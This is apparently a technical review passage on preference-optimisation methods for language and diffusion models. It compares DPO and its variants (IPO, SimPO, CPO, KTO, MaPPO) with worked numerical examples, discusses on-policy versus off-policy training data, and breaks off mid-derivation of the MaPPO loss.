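# Preference optimisation with prior knowledge and semi-on-policy data for language and diffusion models

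## What is being trained, and where its samples come from

Preference optimisation adjusts a generative model so that its outputs come closer to what people prefer. It uses comparisons in which a judge has picked the better of two outputs for the same prompt. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which appeared in 2023, trains on these comparisons without the separate reinforcement-learning stage that earlier methods needed. Researchers have since extended it from chat assistants to image generators and protein design. Any such method needs an objective and a supply of outputs to compare. Papers tend to define the objective carefully but describe the source of the outputs loosely, which makes their results harder to compare than they look.

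### Models, pairs and scores

Mathematically, a generative model is a probability distribution π(y | x) over possible outputs y for a given prompt x. Reinforcement learning researchers call such a distribution a policy, and the preference literature uses the same term. A language model produces tokens (words or pieces of words) one after another, so the probability of a whole response is the probability of the first token given the prompt, times that of the second given the prompt and the first, and so on. Anyone with the model's weights can therefore compute the probability of any text under the model, including text the model didn't generate, and DPO depends on this.

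Preference training usually starts from a model that has already gone through supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which raises the probability the model gives to good responses collected for a set of prompts. SFT gets a model to follow instructions, but its data contain only good examples and don't rank one acceptable answer above another. As an example of what SFT leaves out, *SIMPLEMIX* (Li and Khashabi, 2025) notes that people often prefer a response that is structured and concise yet complete. Preference pairs supply the missing ranking. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) writes each record as a triplet of a prompt, a winning response and a losing response.

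A reward model turns such pairs into numbers. It is usually a language model with a small extra layer that returns a single score r(x, y) for a response. The Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952, connects the scores of two responses A and B to the chance that a judge prefers A:

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / [exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))] = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z))

Suppose A scores 2 and B scores 1. The difference is 1 and σ(1) is about 0.73, so the formula predicts that A wins about 73 comparisons in 100. A difference of 3 would give about 95 in 100, and equal scores would give an even split. Adding 10 to both scores would not change the prediction, because only the difference between scores matters, as Lambert (2025) points out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*.

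To fit the reward model, developers minimise −log σ(r(winner) − r(loser)), averaged over the pairs. In the example, the loss is 0.31 if the judge picked A and 1.31 if the judge picked B, so a surprising label changes the scores more. The formula is only an approximation, though Lambert calls it a useful one. Because it gives each output a single score, it cannot represent circular preferences (A over B, B over C, C over A), and it averages the preferences of judges who disagree.

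### Reward minus a penalty for drifting

With a reward model in hand, the obvious next step is to train the policy for the highest possible score. The trouble is that the scores are estimates, and hard optimisation finds the places where the estimates are wrong. The standard objective therefore subtracts a penalty:

maximise E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π_θ ‖ π_ref)

Here E is an average over prompts x from a dataset and outputs y that the policy generates for them. The policy π_θ has weights θ, which training adjusts. The reference model π_ref is frozen and is normally the SFT model from which training began. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the average of log[π_θ(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] over the policy's own outputs. It is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities and grows as the policy moves probability onto outputs that are unlikely under the reference model. The positive constant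 β sets how heavily the objective penalises this divergence.

Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*, justify the penalty as a way to keep the policy from exploiting the reward model's errors. Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) give good evidence of this danger in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*. They treated KL divergence as a training budget and plotted the policy's win rate against it, using a separate preference model as a stand-in for the ground truth. On all four of their open datasets, the win rate rose at first and then fell as the policy drifted further.

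A toy case shows how much β matters. A prompt has only two possible responses, with rewards of 2 and 1, and the reference model gives each a probability of 50%. The best policy multiplies each reference probability by exp(r/β), where r is the reward, and rescales the results to sum to one. The better response then gets 73% when β = 1 and 99.995% when β = 0.1. The 73% matches the Bradley-Terry example above because of the link between rewards and probabilities that DPO uses to train the policy without fitting a reward model first.

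### How a diffusion model differs

Many image generators are diffusion models, which work differently from models that produce tokens in order. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (Lai, Song and colleagues, 2025) describes a fixed process that gradually turns data into noise and a learned process that turns noise back into data.

Training needs only one step of this at a time. Take an image x₀, pick a random step t, and mix in random Gaussian noise ε:

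x_t = √a · x₀ + √(1 − a) · ε

The number a depends on the step and shrinks towards 0 as t grows. At a = 0.64, for example, the image is scaled by 0.8 and the noise by 0.6. The network receives the noisy image and predicts the noise. The denoising error is the squared difference between the predicted noise and the added noise, ‖ε_θ(x_t) − ε‖². Training lowers the average of this error over many images, steps and draws of noise. To make a new image, the model starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time.

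This creates two difficulties for preference training. First, a finished image's probability is not a short product of token probabilities, so it is hard to compute exactly. Lowering the denoising error raises a lower bound on the log-probability, and *SePPO* (Zhang, Lan and colleagues, 2024) relies on this when it uses denoising errors in place of DPO's log-probabilities. (The paper is now titled *Bridging SFT and DPO for Diffusion Model Alignment with Self-Sampling Preference Optimization*.) Second, each image takes many passes through the network, so fresh samples are slow to generate.

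### Whose outputs, and when

Training samples differ in where they come from and when they are generated. *On-policy* samples come from the model being trained, while *off-policy* samples come from another source, such as a different model or a person. *Offline* training uses a set of outputs completed before training starts, while *online* training keeps generating new ones. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Post-Training*, keep the two distinctions separate, but many authors merge them. Tang and colleagues define an online algorithm as one that samples from the current policy and an offline algorithm as one that uses a fixed dataset, so their definitions combine source and timing. Zhang and colleagues use "off-policy" for methods with a fixed preference dataset, although having a fixed dataset is a matter of timing. Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Improvement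 and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, more carefully describe the data of ordinary DPO as both offline and off-policy.

All four combinations exist in practice:

| | Offline: outputs fixed beforehand | Online: outputs generated during training |
|---|---|---|
| **On-policy** | DPO on pairs that the starting model generated before training | DPO on pairs from the latest weights, renewed at every update |
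| **Off-policy** | DPO on UltraFeedback, a dataset of responses from a pool of other models | Training on outputs from a copy of the model that is one update old |

The two offline cells come from the same experiment. Li and Khashabi took 60,000 UltraFeedback prompts and trained once on the dataset's responses and once on responses sampled from their SFT model, with a reward model choosing winner and loser. More extreme off-policy data are also common. Lambert reports that the preference data for the open language model Olmo 3 take winners from Qwen 3 32B and losers from Qwen 3 0.6B, so the model being trained generated neither response.

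Online training can be off-policy for an engineering reason. In the set-up of *INTELLECT-3* (2025), some processors generate outputs while others compute weight updates. The generators would sit idle if they waited for each new set of weights, so they keep using the old ones. In the simplest version, their outputs come from weights that are one step old. *Soft Policy Optimization* (2025) uses the name "online off-policy" in its subtitle, and *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies nearly the same phrase to earlier work on asynchronous training from human feedback.

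Semi-online training belongs between the two on-policy cells. In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) generate responses with a copy of the policy that they refresh every s updates. Training is fully online at s = 1 and offline at s = ∞, where the starting model generates every response. The intermediate settings they tried were 5, 10 and 100. Between refreshes, the samples strictly belong in the off-policy row. At s = 100, for example, the last batch before a refresh comes from weights 99 updates old.

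Semi-policy training, the scheme of Zhang and colleagues, takes the two images in each pair from different cells of the table. The winner comes from a fixed dataset, so it is off-policy and offline. The method generates the rival during training, using a randomly chosen saved checkpoint of the model. Zhang and colleagues call these rivals on-policy, but they fit better in the off-policy online cell, because the checkpoints usually lag behind the current model, though they are closely related to it. In their comparison of ways to choose the checkpoint, they saved one every 30 updates over seven rounds. By the seventh round, a random draw had a one in seven chance of picking the newest checkpoint, and even that one fell behind the current model as the round went on. *Towards General Preference Alignment* (2026) describes SePPO as building its pairs with samples from the current policy and an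 auxiliary one, but the algorithm that Zhang and colleagues give generates images only from saved checkpoints and takes every winner from the dataset.

The word "on-policy" has a strict and a loose sense. Lambert notes that in reinforcement learning it means data from the model exactly as it currently is, while writers on preference tuning also use it for samples from the same version of the model, such as the SFT checkpoint before any preference training. Li and Khashabi use the loose sense and acknowledge the difference in a footnote. In the strict sense, the on-policy offline cell is accurate only for the first update, because the policy then changes and the stored samples don't. Even freshly drawn samples become off-policy if training reuses them after an update. Tajwar and colleagues treat sample reuse as a separate property of a method, and note that the reinforcement-learning algorithm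 PPO can use one response for several updates. So a finding that "on-policy data helps" may concern samples drawn at every step or samples drawn once at the start, which require very different amounts of compute.

### What fresh samples cost

Lanchantin and colleagues used 32 H200 GPUs for training and another 8 just to generate responses, or 16 when they trained on two kinds of task together. The engineering can be as much of an obstacle as the hardware, so *Property-driven Protein Inverse Folding With Multi-Objective Preference Alignment* (2026) uses semi-online DPO, which lets generation and scoring run in large batches separately from training.

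Fresh outputs also have no labels, and people are too slow and expensive to label them during a training run. *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) describes one alternative, online AI feedback, in which another language model chooses between two responses sampled from the current model. Lanchantin and colleagues used a reward model for open-ended prompts and paired the highest-scoring response with the lowest. For mathematics, they had a program check answers against a known solution, then drew the winner at random from the correct responses and the loser from the incorrect ones. They skipped problems where the responses were all correct or all incorrect, since these gave no pair. Such a checker is about as good as any judge can be. A reward model is weaker because, as Tajwar and colleagues observe, it has usually been trained on the same sort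 of stored comparisons that offline methods use, so scoring new samples with it adds no new human judgement.

Stored pairs need no generation during training, and some record real human choices, as in Pick-a-Pic, a dataset of human-rated image pairs from various models. But they may be very different from what the model now produces. Kim and colleagues warn that fixed data can cause distribution shift, a mismatch between the outputs in the dataset and those of the policy, and can reinforce the flaws of whichever model generated the data. A losing output from a very small model shows errors that a stronger model may never have made, and a dataset collected before training cannot contain the errors that training introduces.

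## The DPO loss and its main variants

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) derives the DPO loss from the penalised objective by using the policy itself as the reward model. The derivation is short, and most of the later variants change a single line of it.

### From the objective to the loss

For one prompt x, the objective is the policy's average of r(x, y) − β log[π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)]. Dividing by −β turns this into a quantity to minimise, the average of log[π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] − r(x, y)/β. Now define a new distribution:

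π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x), where Z(x) = Σ_y π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β)

The normalising constant Z(x) is the sum of the numerator over every possible response, which makes the probabilities sum to one. Written in terms of π*, the quantity to minimise becomes KL(π ‖ π*) − log Z(x). Training can't change Z(x), because it depends only on the reference model and the reward. The KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the best policy is π*, which follows the same reweighting rule as the toy case with two responses.

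Earlier researchers already had this formula, but Z(x) made it hard to use. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens there are about 10^470 different responses of 100 tokens, and Z(x) sums over all of them. Rafailov and colleagues instead ran the formula backwards. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β log[π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] + β log Z(x)

The first term on the right is the implicit reward. In the toy case (rewards of 2 and 1, reference probabilities of 50% each, β = 1), the implicit rewards are 0.38 and −0.62, and log Z is 1.62. Adding 1.62 to each gives back 2 and 1.

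The Bradley-Terry model needs only the difference between the winner's reward and the loser's. Both rewards contain the same β log Z(x), because both responses answer the same prompt, so it drops out of the subtraction. What remains is the margin m, which anyone with the two models can compute:

m = β log[π_θ(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x)] − β log[π_θ(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x)]

L_DPO = −log σ(m), averaged over the preference pairs

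Here y_w is the winner and y_l the loser. This is the ordinary reward-model loss with implicit rewards in place of scores.

The cancellation works only if both rewards have the same coefficient. If we halve the loser's reward before subtracting in the toy case, the true difference is 2 − 0.5 = 1.5, but the implicit rewards give 0.38 + 0.31 = 0.69. The missing 0.81 is half of log Z. In general, a coefficient c on the loser's reward leaves behind (1 − c) · β log Z(x), which varies from prompt to prompt and which nobody can compute for a real language model. Rafailov and colleagues' proof that only differences between rewards matter also depends on equal coefficients, so it doesn't cover losses such as the one in *MaPPO* (Lan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), which multiplies the loser's reward by the reward gap.

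DPO keeps two models in memory, while classic reinforcement learning from human feedback keeps four, according to a survey by Xiao, Wang and colleagues of work up to September 2025. The derivation of DPO assumes that preferences follow the Bradley-Terry formula, and the trained model can be relied on to approach π* only if the pairs sample the possible responses widely enough. The derivation also takes the reference model as given. When the pairs came from some other model, Rafailov and colleagues first fine-tune on the preferred responses and use the result as the reference, which reduces the mismatch between the reference and the model that produced the pairs.

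The DPO experiments used models of up to 6 billion parameters. On summaries of Reddit posts, GPT-4 preferred DPO's output to the human-written summary about 61% of the time, compared with 57% for the reinforcement-learning algorithm PPO. When human raters compared summaries from the two methods, they chose DPO's 58% of the time. In a film-review task where the true reward function was known, DPO achieved higher reward than PPO at every level of KL divergence.

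### What one update does

The gradient shows how training acts on a single pair. With r̂ for the implicit reward, it is

∇L_DPO = −β · σ(r̂_l − r̂_w) · [∇log π_θ(y_w | x) − ∇log π_θ(y_l | x)]

A training step moves the weights against the gradient, so the terms in the bracket push the winner's log-probability up and the loser's down. The factor σ(r̂_l − r̂_w) decides how hard. It equals 0.5 at the start of training, when the policy and the reference model agree. It approaches 1 for pairs that the policy ranks badly wrong, and 0 for pairs that it already separates well. Rafailov and colleagues found that the model can degenerate without this factor. (An appendix to their paper prints the factor with winner and loser swapped, which would put most weight on the pairs that need it least. The version in the main text is correct.)

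β appears both as an overall multiplier and inside the implicit rewards. Its effect there is easy to underestimate. At the usual setting of β = 0.1, the winner's probability relative to the loser's must grow by a factor of e^30, about ten trillion, before the margin reaches 3 and the weight falls below 0.05. A small β thus lets a pair go on pushing long after the policy has learned to prefer the winner.

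### A lower loss with a less likely winner

It would be natural to assume that DPO makes winners more likely. The loss doesn't require this, as a small example shows. Take β = 0.1 and a reference model that gives the winner a probability of 0.10 and the loser 0.20. Compare two policies that training might reach:

| | Winner | Loser | All other responses | Margin | DPO loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
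| Reference model | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0 | 0.693 |
| Policy A | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.75 | 0.110 | 0.640 |
| Policy B | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.94 | 0.230 | 0.585 |

Policy B has the lower loss even though it halved the winner's probability, because the margin depends only on the ratio of the winner's probability to the loser's. Most people would choose policy A, which made the winner more likely and the loser less likely, but it only tripled that ratio, from 1:2 to 3:2, while policy B multiplied it by ten, to 5:1. A policy that gave the winner a probability of 0.0005 and the loser 0.0001 would have the same loss as policy B, with 99.94% of its probability on responses that no judge compared.

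Lowering the loser's probability also improves the ratio with a smaller change than raising the winner's does. Halving the loser's probability from 0.02 to 0.01 increases the margin as much as doubling the winner's from 0.10 to 0.20, but moves only a tenth as much probability. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) attributes this to the curvature of the logarithm and warns that the loser's term can dominate training. The paper also reports that probability shifts towards responses outside the data.

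Real models often behave like policy B. Lan and colleagues examined one pair in which both responses were correct solutions to the same arithmetic problem. DPO lowered the winner's log-probability from −14.3 to −121.5 and the loser's from −43.4 to −443.2. *DPO-Shift* (2025) found that the most likely winners and the most likely losers both became much less likely after DPO.

### Where the probability goes

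Researchers noticed the fall in the winner's probability soon after DPO was introduced. *From r to Q* (Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) cites Pal and colleagues for the observation, who had proposed a modified loss called DPO-Positive earlier that year. *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* (Ren and Sutherland, 2024) gives the fullest account of where the lost probability goes and names this shift the squeezing effect. Other papers call the fall itself likelihood displacement.

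Their explanation starts with how a language model produces probabilities. The network gives each candidate token a score called a logit, and the softmax function exponentiates the logits and rescales the results to sum to one. Suppose four tokens have probabilities of 60%, 25%, 10% and 5%, and training pushes down the 5% token. The gradient step lowers that token's logit and raises each other token's logit in proportion to its current probability. With a step size of 1, the new probabilities are about 71%, 21%, 7% and 1%. Only the most likely token gains probability, and the two middle tokens lose some even though the step targeted only the 5% token.

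Ren and Sutherland prove that a push of this kind always lowers the target's probability and raises that of the most likely alternative. They also report that the squeeze tends to be stronger when the distribution is already peaked, as it usually is in a pretrained model, and when the target was already unlikely. Losers from another source are often unlikely under the model being trained, which is one reason to expect trouble with off-policy pairs.

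That proof covers only a downward push, but DPO also pushes the winner up. If the winner and loser were single tokens competing for the same position, and each logit could move freely, the side effects of the two pushes would cancel exactly. In the example above, with the 10% token as winner and the 5% token as loser, the winner would rise to about 24% and the favourite would fall to 53%. Whole responses are different because, once their texts diverge, the push against the loser acts in contexts where no push for the winner offsets it. The shared weights also carry its effects to other text. Ren and Sutherland acknowledge that the interplay is more complicated in a real model than in their proof.

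Their measurements still fit the account well. They trained Pythia and Qwen models of 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters on 5,000 pairs, and tracked the log-probabilities of winners, losers and rephrasings of both for 500 of the prompts. All of these became less likely during DPO. To find where the probability had gone, they took the model's most probable token at each position, given the winner's text up to that point. The log-probability of this sequence rose from −113 to −63 in eight passes through the data. The most probable tokens needn't form a good answer, and Ren and Sutherland suggest that such peaked distributions explain why some models repeat phrases after preference training.

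Other work looks for the cause in the preference pairs. *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024) finds that displacement arises when the model represents winner and loser in similar ways. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) updated a model on one pair at a time. The winner's probability rose, the loser's fell and those of unrelated responses barely changed, but those of responses close in meaning also rose. This suggests that winners lose probability partly because pairs interfere with one another. For models that take both images and text, *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025) attributes the problem to easy losers, which the model already separates from the winner. Their loss is small, but DPO's weighting doesn't reduce their gradient enough.

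These causes can coexist. A pair of very similar responses and a pair with an extremely bad rejected response both give the model little information about what makes a response good, and each can cause harm in a different way.

### Is the fall a fault?

Rafailov and colleagues (2024) argue that the theory predicts some decline. The average implicit reward over the reference model's own outputs equals −β · KL(π_ref ‖ π_θ), which is zero at the start and must become negative as soon as the policy moves. If the reference model was fine-tuned on the winners, they are typical of its outputs, so their average implicit reward should fall too. In a test on Reddit summaries with a 2.8-billion-parameter model, the implicit rewards of both winners and losers declined when fine-tuning came first. Without it, the winners' implicit rewards stayed above zero.

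The argument concerns averages, however, and gives little indication of how far any particular winner's probability should fall. Policy A satisfies the same identity even though its winner became more likely. The closed-form solution gives a better test, because it shows that the ideal policy raises the probability of exactly those responses whose reward is above β log Z(x), a kind of average reward for the reference model's outputs. A winner should therefore become more likely if it is better than what the model usually writes, and less likely if it is worse and merely beat a terrible rival. A preference label alone doesn't distinguish these cases.

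*Differential Information Distribution* (2025) gives a different defence of the decline in winners' probability. It suggests that broad goals such as following instructions well require the policy to spread its probability more evenly. Winners are often among the most probable responses under the reference model, so they lose probability as the distribution flattens. Ren and Sutherland's models instead put more probability on their most likely tokens as training went on. When winners decline, checking whether the distribution is flattening or sharpening can therefore help show which explanation fits.

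*Unintentional Unalignment* gives good evidence that the harmful version happens. It reports cases in which probability moved from the preferred response to one with the opposite meaning. When the training data was meant to teach a model to refuse unsafe requests, this shift made the model less safe. The paper scores each pair by how similar the model's internal representations of the two responses are. Dropping the most similar pairs prevented the damage.

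Ren and Sutherland's counterintuitive remedy is to fine-tune on the rejected responses as well as the preferred ones before DPO, so that the rejected responses are less unlikely when DPO starts to lower their probability. With ChatGPT as judge, the resulting model won 47% of comparisons against the standard recipe before DPO, 69% after four passes of DPO and 67% after six. With Claude as judge, it won 47%, 60% and 54%. The model therefore beat the standard recipe after DPO on this test, but the size of its advantage depended a lot on the judge.

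*Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (Luo, Deng and colleagues, 2026) addresses the squeeze by changing the optimiser. Using a simplified model with fixed features, Luo and colleagues show that the downward push makes errors grow fastest in the directions where the loss curves most sharply. Sharpness-aware minimisation computes each gradient at slightly shifted weights, which adds a correction for curvature. For the loser's term, the shift must go in the opposite direction from usual, or the squeeze gets worse. The standard method nearly doubles the computation needed for training, so they shift only the output layer, which adds almost no computation. In their tests with GPT-2 and a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model, the method raised the winners' probability and stopped the most confident responses from gaining probability.

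### IPO: a margin with a target

The variants below change the loss itself, and the two policies from the example make a handy test of each.

Identity preference optimisation (IPO), from Azar and colleagues, addresses a problem that arises when each pair has only one label, as in most datasets. If the winner wins every recorded comparison, the best Bradley-Terry fit makes the reward difference infinite. The closed-form policy then gives the loser zero probability at any β, so the KL penalty no longer restrains the policy. The loss −log σ(m) keeps falling as m grows and never reaches a minimum.

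IPO replaces the reward in the objective with the probability that the policy's output beats a comparison output. *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* gives the general form, in which a function Ψ transforms this probability before the KL penalty comes off. If Ψ is the log-odds and the Bradley-Terry model holds, the result is the usual objective, because the log-odds equal the reward difference. IPO leaves the probability as it is. A probability can't exceed one, so there is no infinite reward to chase, and the Bradley-Terry assumption is no longer needed. The loss for a pair is

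L_IPO = (m/β − 1/(2β))²

The loss is lowest when m/β equals 1/(2β) and rises on either side. At β = 0.1 the target is 5, which means increasing the probability ratio of winner to loser by a factor of e^5, about 148. Papers scale the formula differently. Some multiply by β to get a target margin of 1/2, while *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) gives a target of 1. The same β can therefore mean different things in two implementations.

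*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends IPO for noisy labels, on the grounds that a mislabelled pair has bounded influence. This is true in the sense that the pair's gradient falls to zero once its log-ratio margin reaches the target. In any single step, though, the gradient of IPO's squared loss grows with the margin's distance from the target, while DPO's weight on a pair never exceeds one.

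IPO gives the ratio a finite target but, as *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) points out, doesn't fix the level of either probability. At β = 0.1, policy B still has the lower loss, 7.3 against 15.2, because both policies are short of the target and B is closer. At β = 1, the target drops to 0.5 and B has overshot it, so policy A has the lower loss, 0.36 against 3.2. But a large β creates a different problem. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) proves that a perfect IPO fit can leave a pair in the wrong order if the reference model favoured the loser strongly enough. This happens in the example at β = 1, where a perfect fit moves the ratio of winner to loser from 0.50 to 0.82, so the loser is still more probable.

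### SimPO and CPO: no reference model

*SimPO* (2024), short for simple preference optimisation, drops the reference model. Its reward is the average log-probability per token, and it asks for a minimum lead γ:

L_SimPO = −log σ( (β/|y_w|) · log π_θ(y_w | x) − (β/|y_l|) · log π_θ(y_l | x) − γ )

|y| is the length in tokens. Total log-probability falls with every added token, so it isn't a fair measure for comparing texts of different lengths. A 10-token response with a log-probability of −12 beats a 20-token response with −20 on the total, but loses on the average, at −1.2 against −1.0. The average is also closer to what a decoder looks for when it picks likely text. According to *MDPO* (2025), the normalisation keeps the model from drifting towards longer, worse answers.

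SimPO defines its reward directly instead of deriving it as DPO does, so it no longer solves the KL-penalised objective. Under DPO's derivation, Z(x) would not cancel for responses of different lengths, because their coefficients, β/|y_w| and β/|y_l|, would differ. SimPO's loss also has no term that measures distance from the starting model, so developers have to control drift through β, γ and the length of training. Nor does the loss prevent the winner's probability from falling. For responses of equal length, it prefers policy B at every setting of β and γ, because B has the larger ratio of winner probability to loser probability.

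Dropping the reference model saves memory, but a footnote in *SimPO* acknowledges that DPO can use as little memory if the reference model's passes run separately from training. For a fixed dataset, developers can compute the reference log-probabilities once and store two numbers per pair. The saving matters more when new responses are added during training, since the reference model must then score each of them. A later method, α-DPO, moves between the two losses with a setting α. *Intrinsic Mutual Information as a Modulator for Preference Optimization* (2026) describes it as SimPO at α = 0 and DPO at α = 1.

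Contrastive preference optimisation (CPO) also does without a reference model but adds a term for the winner alone:

L_CPO = −log σ( β log π_θ(y_w | x) − β log π_θ(y_l | x) ) − λ log π_θ(y_w | x)

The first part is the DPO loss with a reference model that gives every response the same probability. The second part is the supervised fine-tuning loss on the winner, weighted by λ. *SynPO* (2025) lists β and λ as the two settings to tune.

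The extra term directly addresses the squeezing effect, because the loss now rises when the winner becomes less likely. In the example, the contrastive part still favours policy B, with a loss of 0.616 against 0.673 for policy A. The fine-tuning part favours policy A by 1.10λ, so A has the lower total loss once λ is above about 0.05. However, CPO also imitates its winners. If they are worse than what the model would write by itself, the term pulls the model towards them, and a larger λ strengthens this effect.

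CPO has a similar structure to the earlier SLiC-HF, which Liu and colleagues describe as combining a fine-tuning term with a loss that falls to zero once the winner's log-probability exceeds the loser's by a fixed amount. ORPO merges a preference term with supervised fine-tuning in a single training stage, so it needs neither a reference model nor a separate SFT run.

### KTO: single responses instead of pairs

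A company with a chat product may have millions of thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks but few cases in which one user compared two answers to the same prompt. Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO) can use such data. It borrows from prospect theory, the account by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky of how people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point. The loss for one response depends on its label:

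desirable: λ_D · [1 − σ(r̂(x, y) − z₀)]

undesirable: λ_U · [1 − σ(z₀ − r̂(x, y))]

KTO uses the same implicit reward r̂ as DPO, so it also needs a reference model. The baseline z₀ estimates how far the policy has moved from the reference model, measured as β times the KL divergence. A desirable response counts as a gain only if its likelihood has risen by more than this general drift. Developers can set the weights λ_D and λ_U to correct for unbalanced data, such as nine good responses for every bad one.

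DPO models a choice between two responses to the same prompt, so Z(x) cancels. KTO instead learns from responses labelled individually as good or bad. It has no second response to subtract, so it uses z₀ as a stand-in for a common baseline. These labels are also weaker evidence of response quality than a direct comparison, because a thumbs-up on an easy question and a thumbs-down on a hard one may reflect the questions more than the answers.

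If pairs are available, KTO can split them and treat each response separately, as *GPO* (2025) notes. In the example, with equal weights, the loss is 0.973 for policy A and 0.943 for policy B, so KTO also favours B. But KTO penalises the fall in the winner's probability separately, and developers can increase that penalty. Policy A has the lower loss when the weight on desirable responses is a little over twice the weight on undesirable ones. Lowering the probability of an already unlikely loser also reduces the loss less and less, because the sigmoid flattens.

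### The losses side by side

| | Loss, for one pair or response | What changes from DPO | Data | Models in training | Settings | Lower loss in the example (β = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | −log σ(m) | – | Pairs | Policy and reference | β | Policy B |
| IPO | (m/β − 1/(2β))² | No Bradley-Terry assumption; the margin has a target | Pairs | Policy and reference | β | Policy B (A at β = 1) |
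| SimPO | −log σ(difference in β × average log-probability per token, minus γ) | No reference model; reward adjusted for length | Pairs | Policy only | β, γ | Policy B, at equal lengths |
| CPO | −log σ(difference in β × log-probability) − λ × winner's log-probability | No reference model; fine-tuning on the winner | Pairs with winners worth imitating | Policy only | β, λ | Policy A if λ is above about 0.05 |
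| KTO | λ_D[1 − σ(r̂ − z₀)] or λ_U[1 − σ(z₀ − r̂)] | Each response judged against a baseline | Single responses marked good or bad | Policy and reference | β, λ_D, λ_U | Policy B at equal weights |

None of this settles which loss trains the best model. Papers that propose a variant nearly always report that it outperforms the alternatives, and a method with more settings has more chances to do so if its developers tune them all. *SimPO* reports consistent gains over DPO and the other methods it tested. *Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025) compared SimPO and KTO with its own method, EXPO, on Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless dialogues. EXPO performed best with only one setting to tune, although the paper notes that SimPO and KTO had benefited from their extra settings.

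Najafi and Fyshe (2025) ran a more informative comparison in *Offline Preference Optimization via Maximum Marginal Likelihood Estimation*. They used DPO, SimPO and their own method, MMPO, to train four models of 135 million to 8 billion parameters on the same mixture of about 73,000 pairs. Each run made five passes over the data, with β set to 0.01, 0.05 or 0.5. They measured win rates on the AlpacaEval 2 benchmark, along with average accuracy on ten tests of general knowledge and reasoning to detect damage to the model's other abilities. DPO and SimPO were both more sensitive to β than MMPO. Again, the comparison was run by the inventors of one of the methods, and their paper gives the SimPO loss without the division by length, which leaves some doubt about the version they tested. Still, the sensitivity to β is a reason for caution about any ranking of losses based on one value of β per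 method.

The study also shows how easily a developer could choose a bad value of β. Najafi and Fyshe first selected settings by reward accuracy, the share of held-out pairs in which the winner's internal score is higher than the loser's. This led them to choose β = 0.01, the smallest value, for every model. For DPO, reward accuracy has the same gap as the loss. Policies A and B both rank the pair correctly, so both would score 100%.

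## Adding prior knowledge of response quality to the loss

A preference label records which of two responses won, but not by how much. DPO therefore treats a narrow win over a good answer the same as a win over nonsense. A reward model's scores contain the missing information, and several methods put them into the loss. One of them, MaPPO (maximum a posteriori preference optimisation), multiplies the losing response's term in the DPO loss by the reward gap. Lan and colleagues present this as Bayesian inference with the scores as prior knowledge, although DPO's reference model already acts as a prior.

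### The reference model as a prior

Bayesian inference multiplies a prior distribution by a factor that measures how well each possibility fits the evidence, then rescales the result into a posterior distribution. The closed-form solution behind DPO, π* ∝ π_ref · exp(r/β), has the same form. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) treats the reference model as the prior, exp(r/β) as the evidence and the best policy as the posterior.

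In the earlier toy case, the reference model split its probability evenly between two responses whose rewards differed by 1, and the better one rose to 73% at β = 1. If this prior had assigned the better response only 10%, the same evidence (a reward difference of 1) would multiply its odds by e, about 2.7, and raise its probability to 23%. Halving β has the same effect as receiving the evidence twice.

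This gives the KL penalty a purpose besides guarding against reward-model errors. Without the penalty, the best policy puts all its probability on the highest-scoring response, even if the reward is perfectly accurate. Korbak and colleagues call this distribution collapse, and link it to the repetitive, less fluent text that pure reward maximisation has produced. The penalty prevents this by keeping the prior's relative probabilities among responses with equal reward. The same approach handles absolute rules. For example, a ban on curse words multiplies the reference probability of any text that contains one by 0 and leaves the probabilities of all other texts in their original proportions.

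The equivalence is well established. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) repeats the proof for whole agent trajectories and notes that it was already in the control literature. But the equivalence doesn't settle practical questions, and Korbak and colleagues admit that it offers little help with choosing settings.

That prior is a distribution over outputs, but one can also put a prior on the policy itself. Maximum likelihood, the method behind DPO, chooses the weights that make the recorded labels most probable. Maximum a posteriori (MAP) estimation maximises the product of this likelihood and a prior on the weights, which means adding −log(prior) to the loss. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Failure Trajectories* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes DPO as a MAP estimate whose prior favours policies close to the reference model. This description fits the paper's own loss, which adds an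 explicit KL term to the DPO loss. Plain DPO has no such term and uses the reference model only to compute the implicit rewards. Lan and colleagues are therefore right to call DPO a maximum-likelihood method, so a prior on the rewards can still be added.

### The MaPPO loss

Write g for the reward gap, and r̂_w and r̂_l for the implicit rewards of winner and loser. For each pair, Lan and colleagues define a prior

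p = [exp(r̂_w) + exp(r̂_l)] / [exp(r̂_w) + exp(g · r̂_l)]

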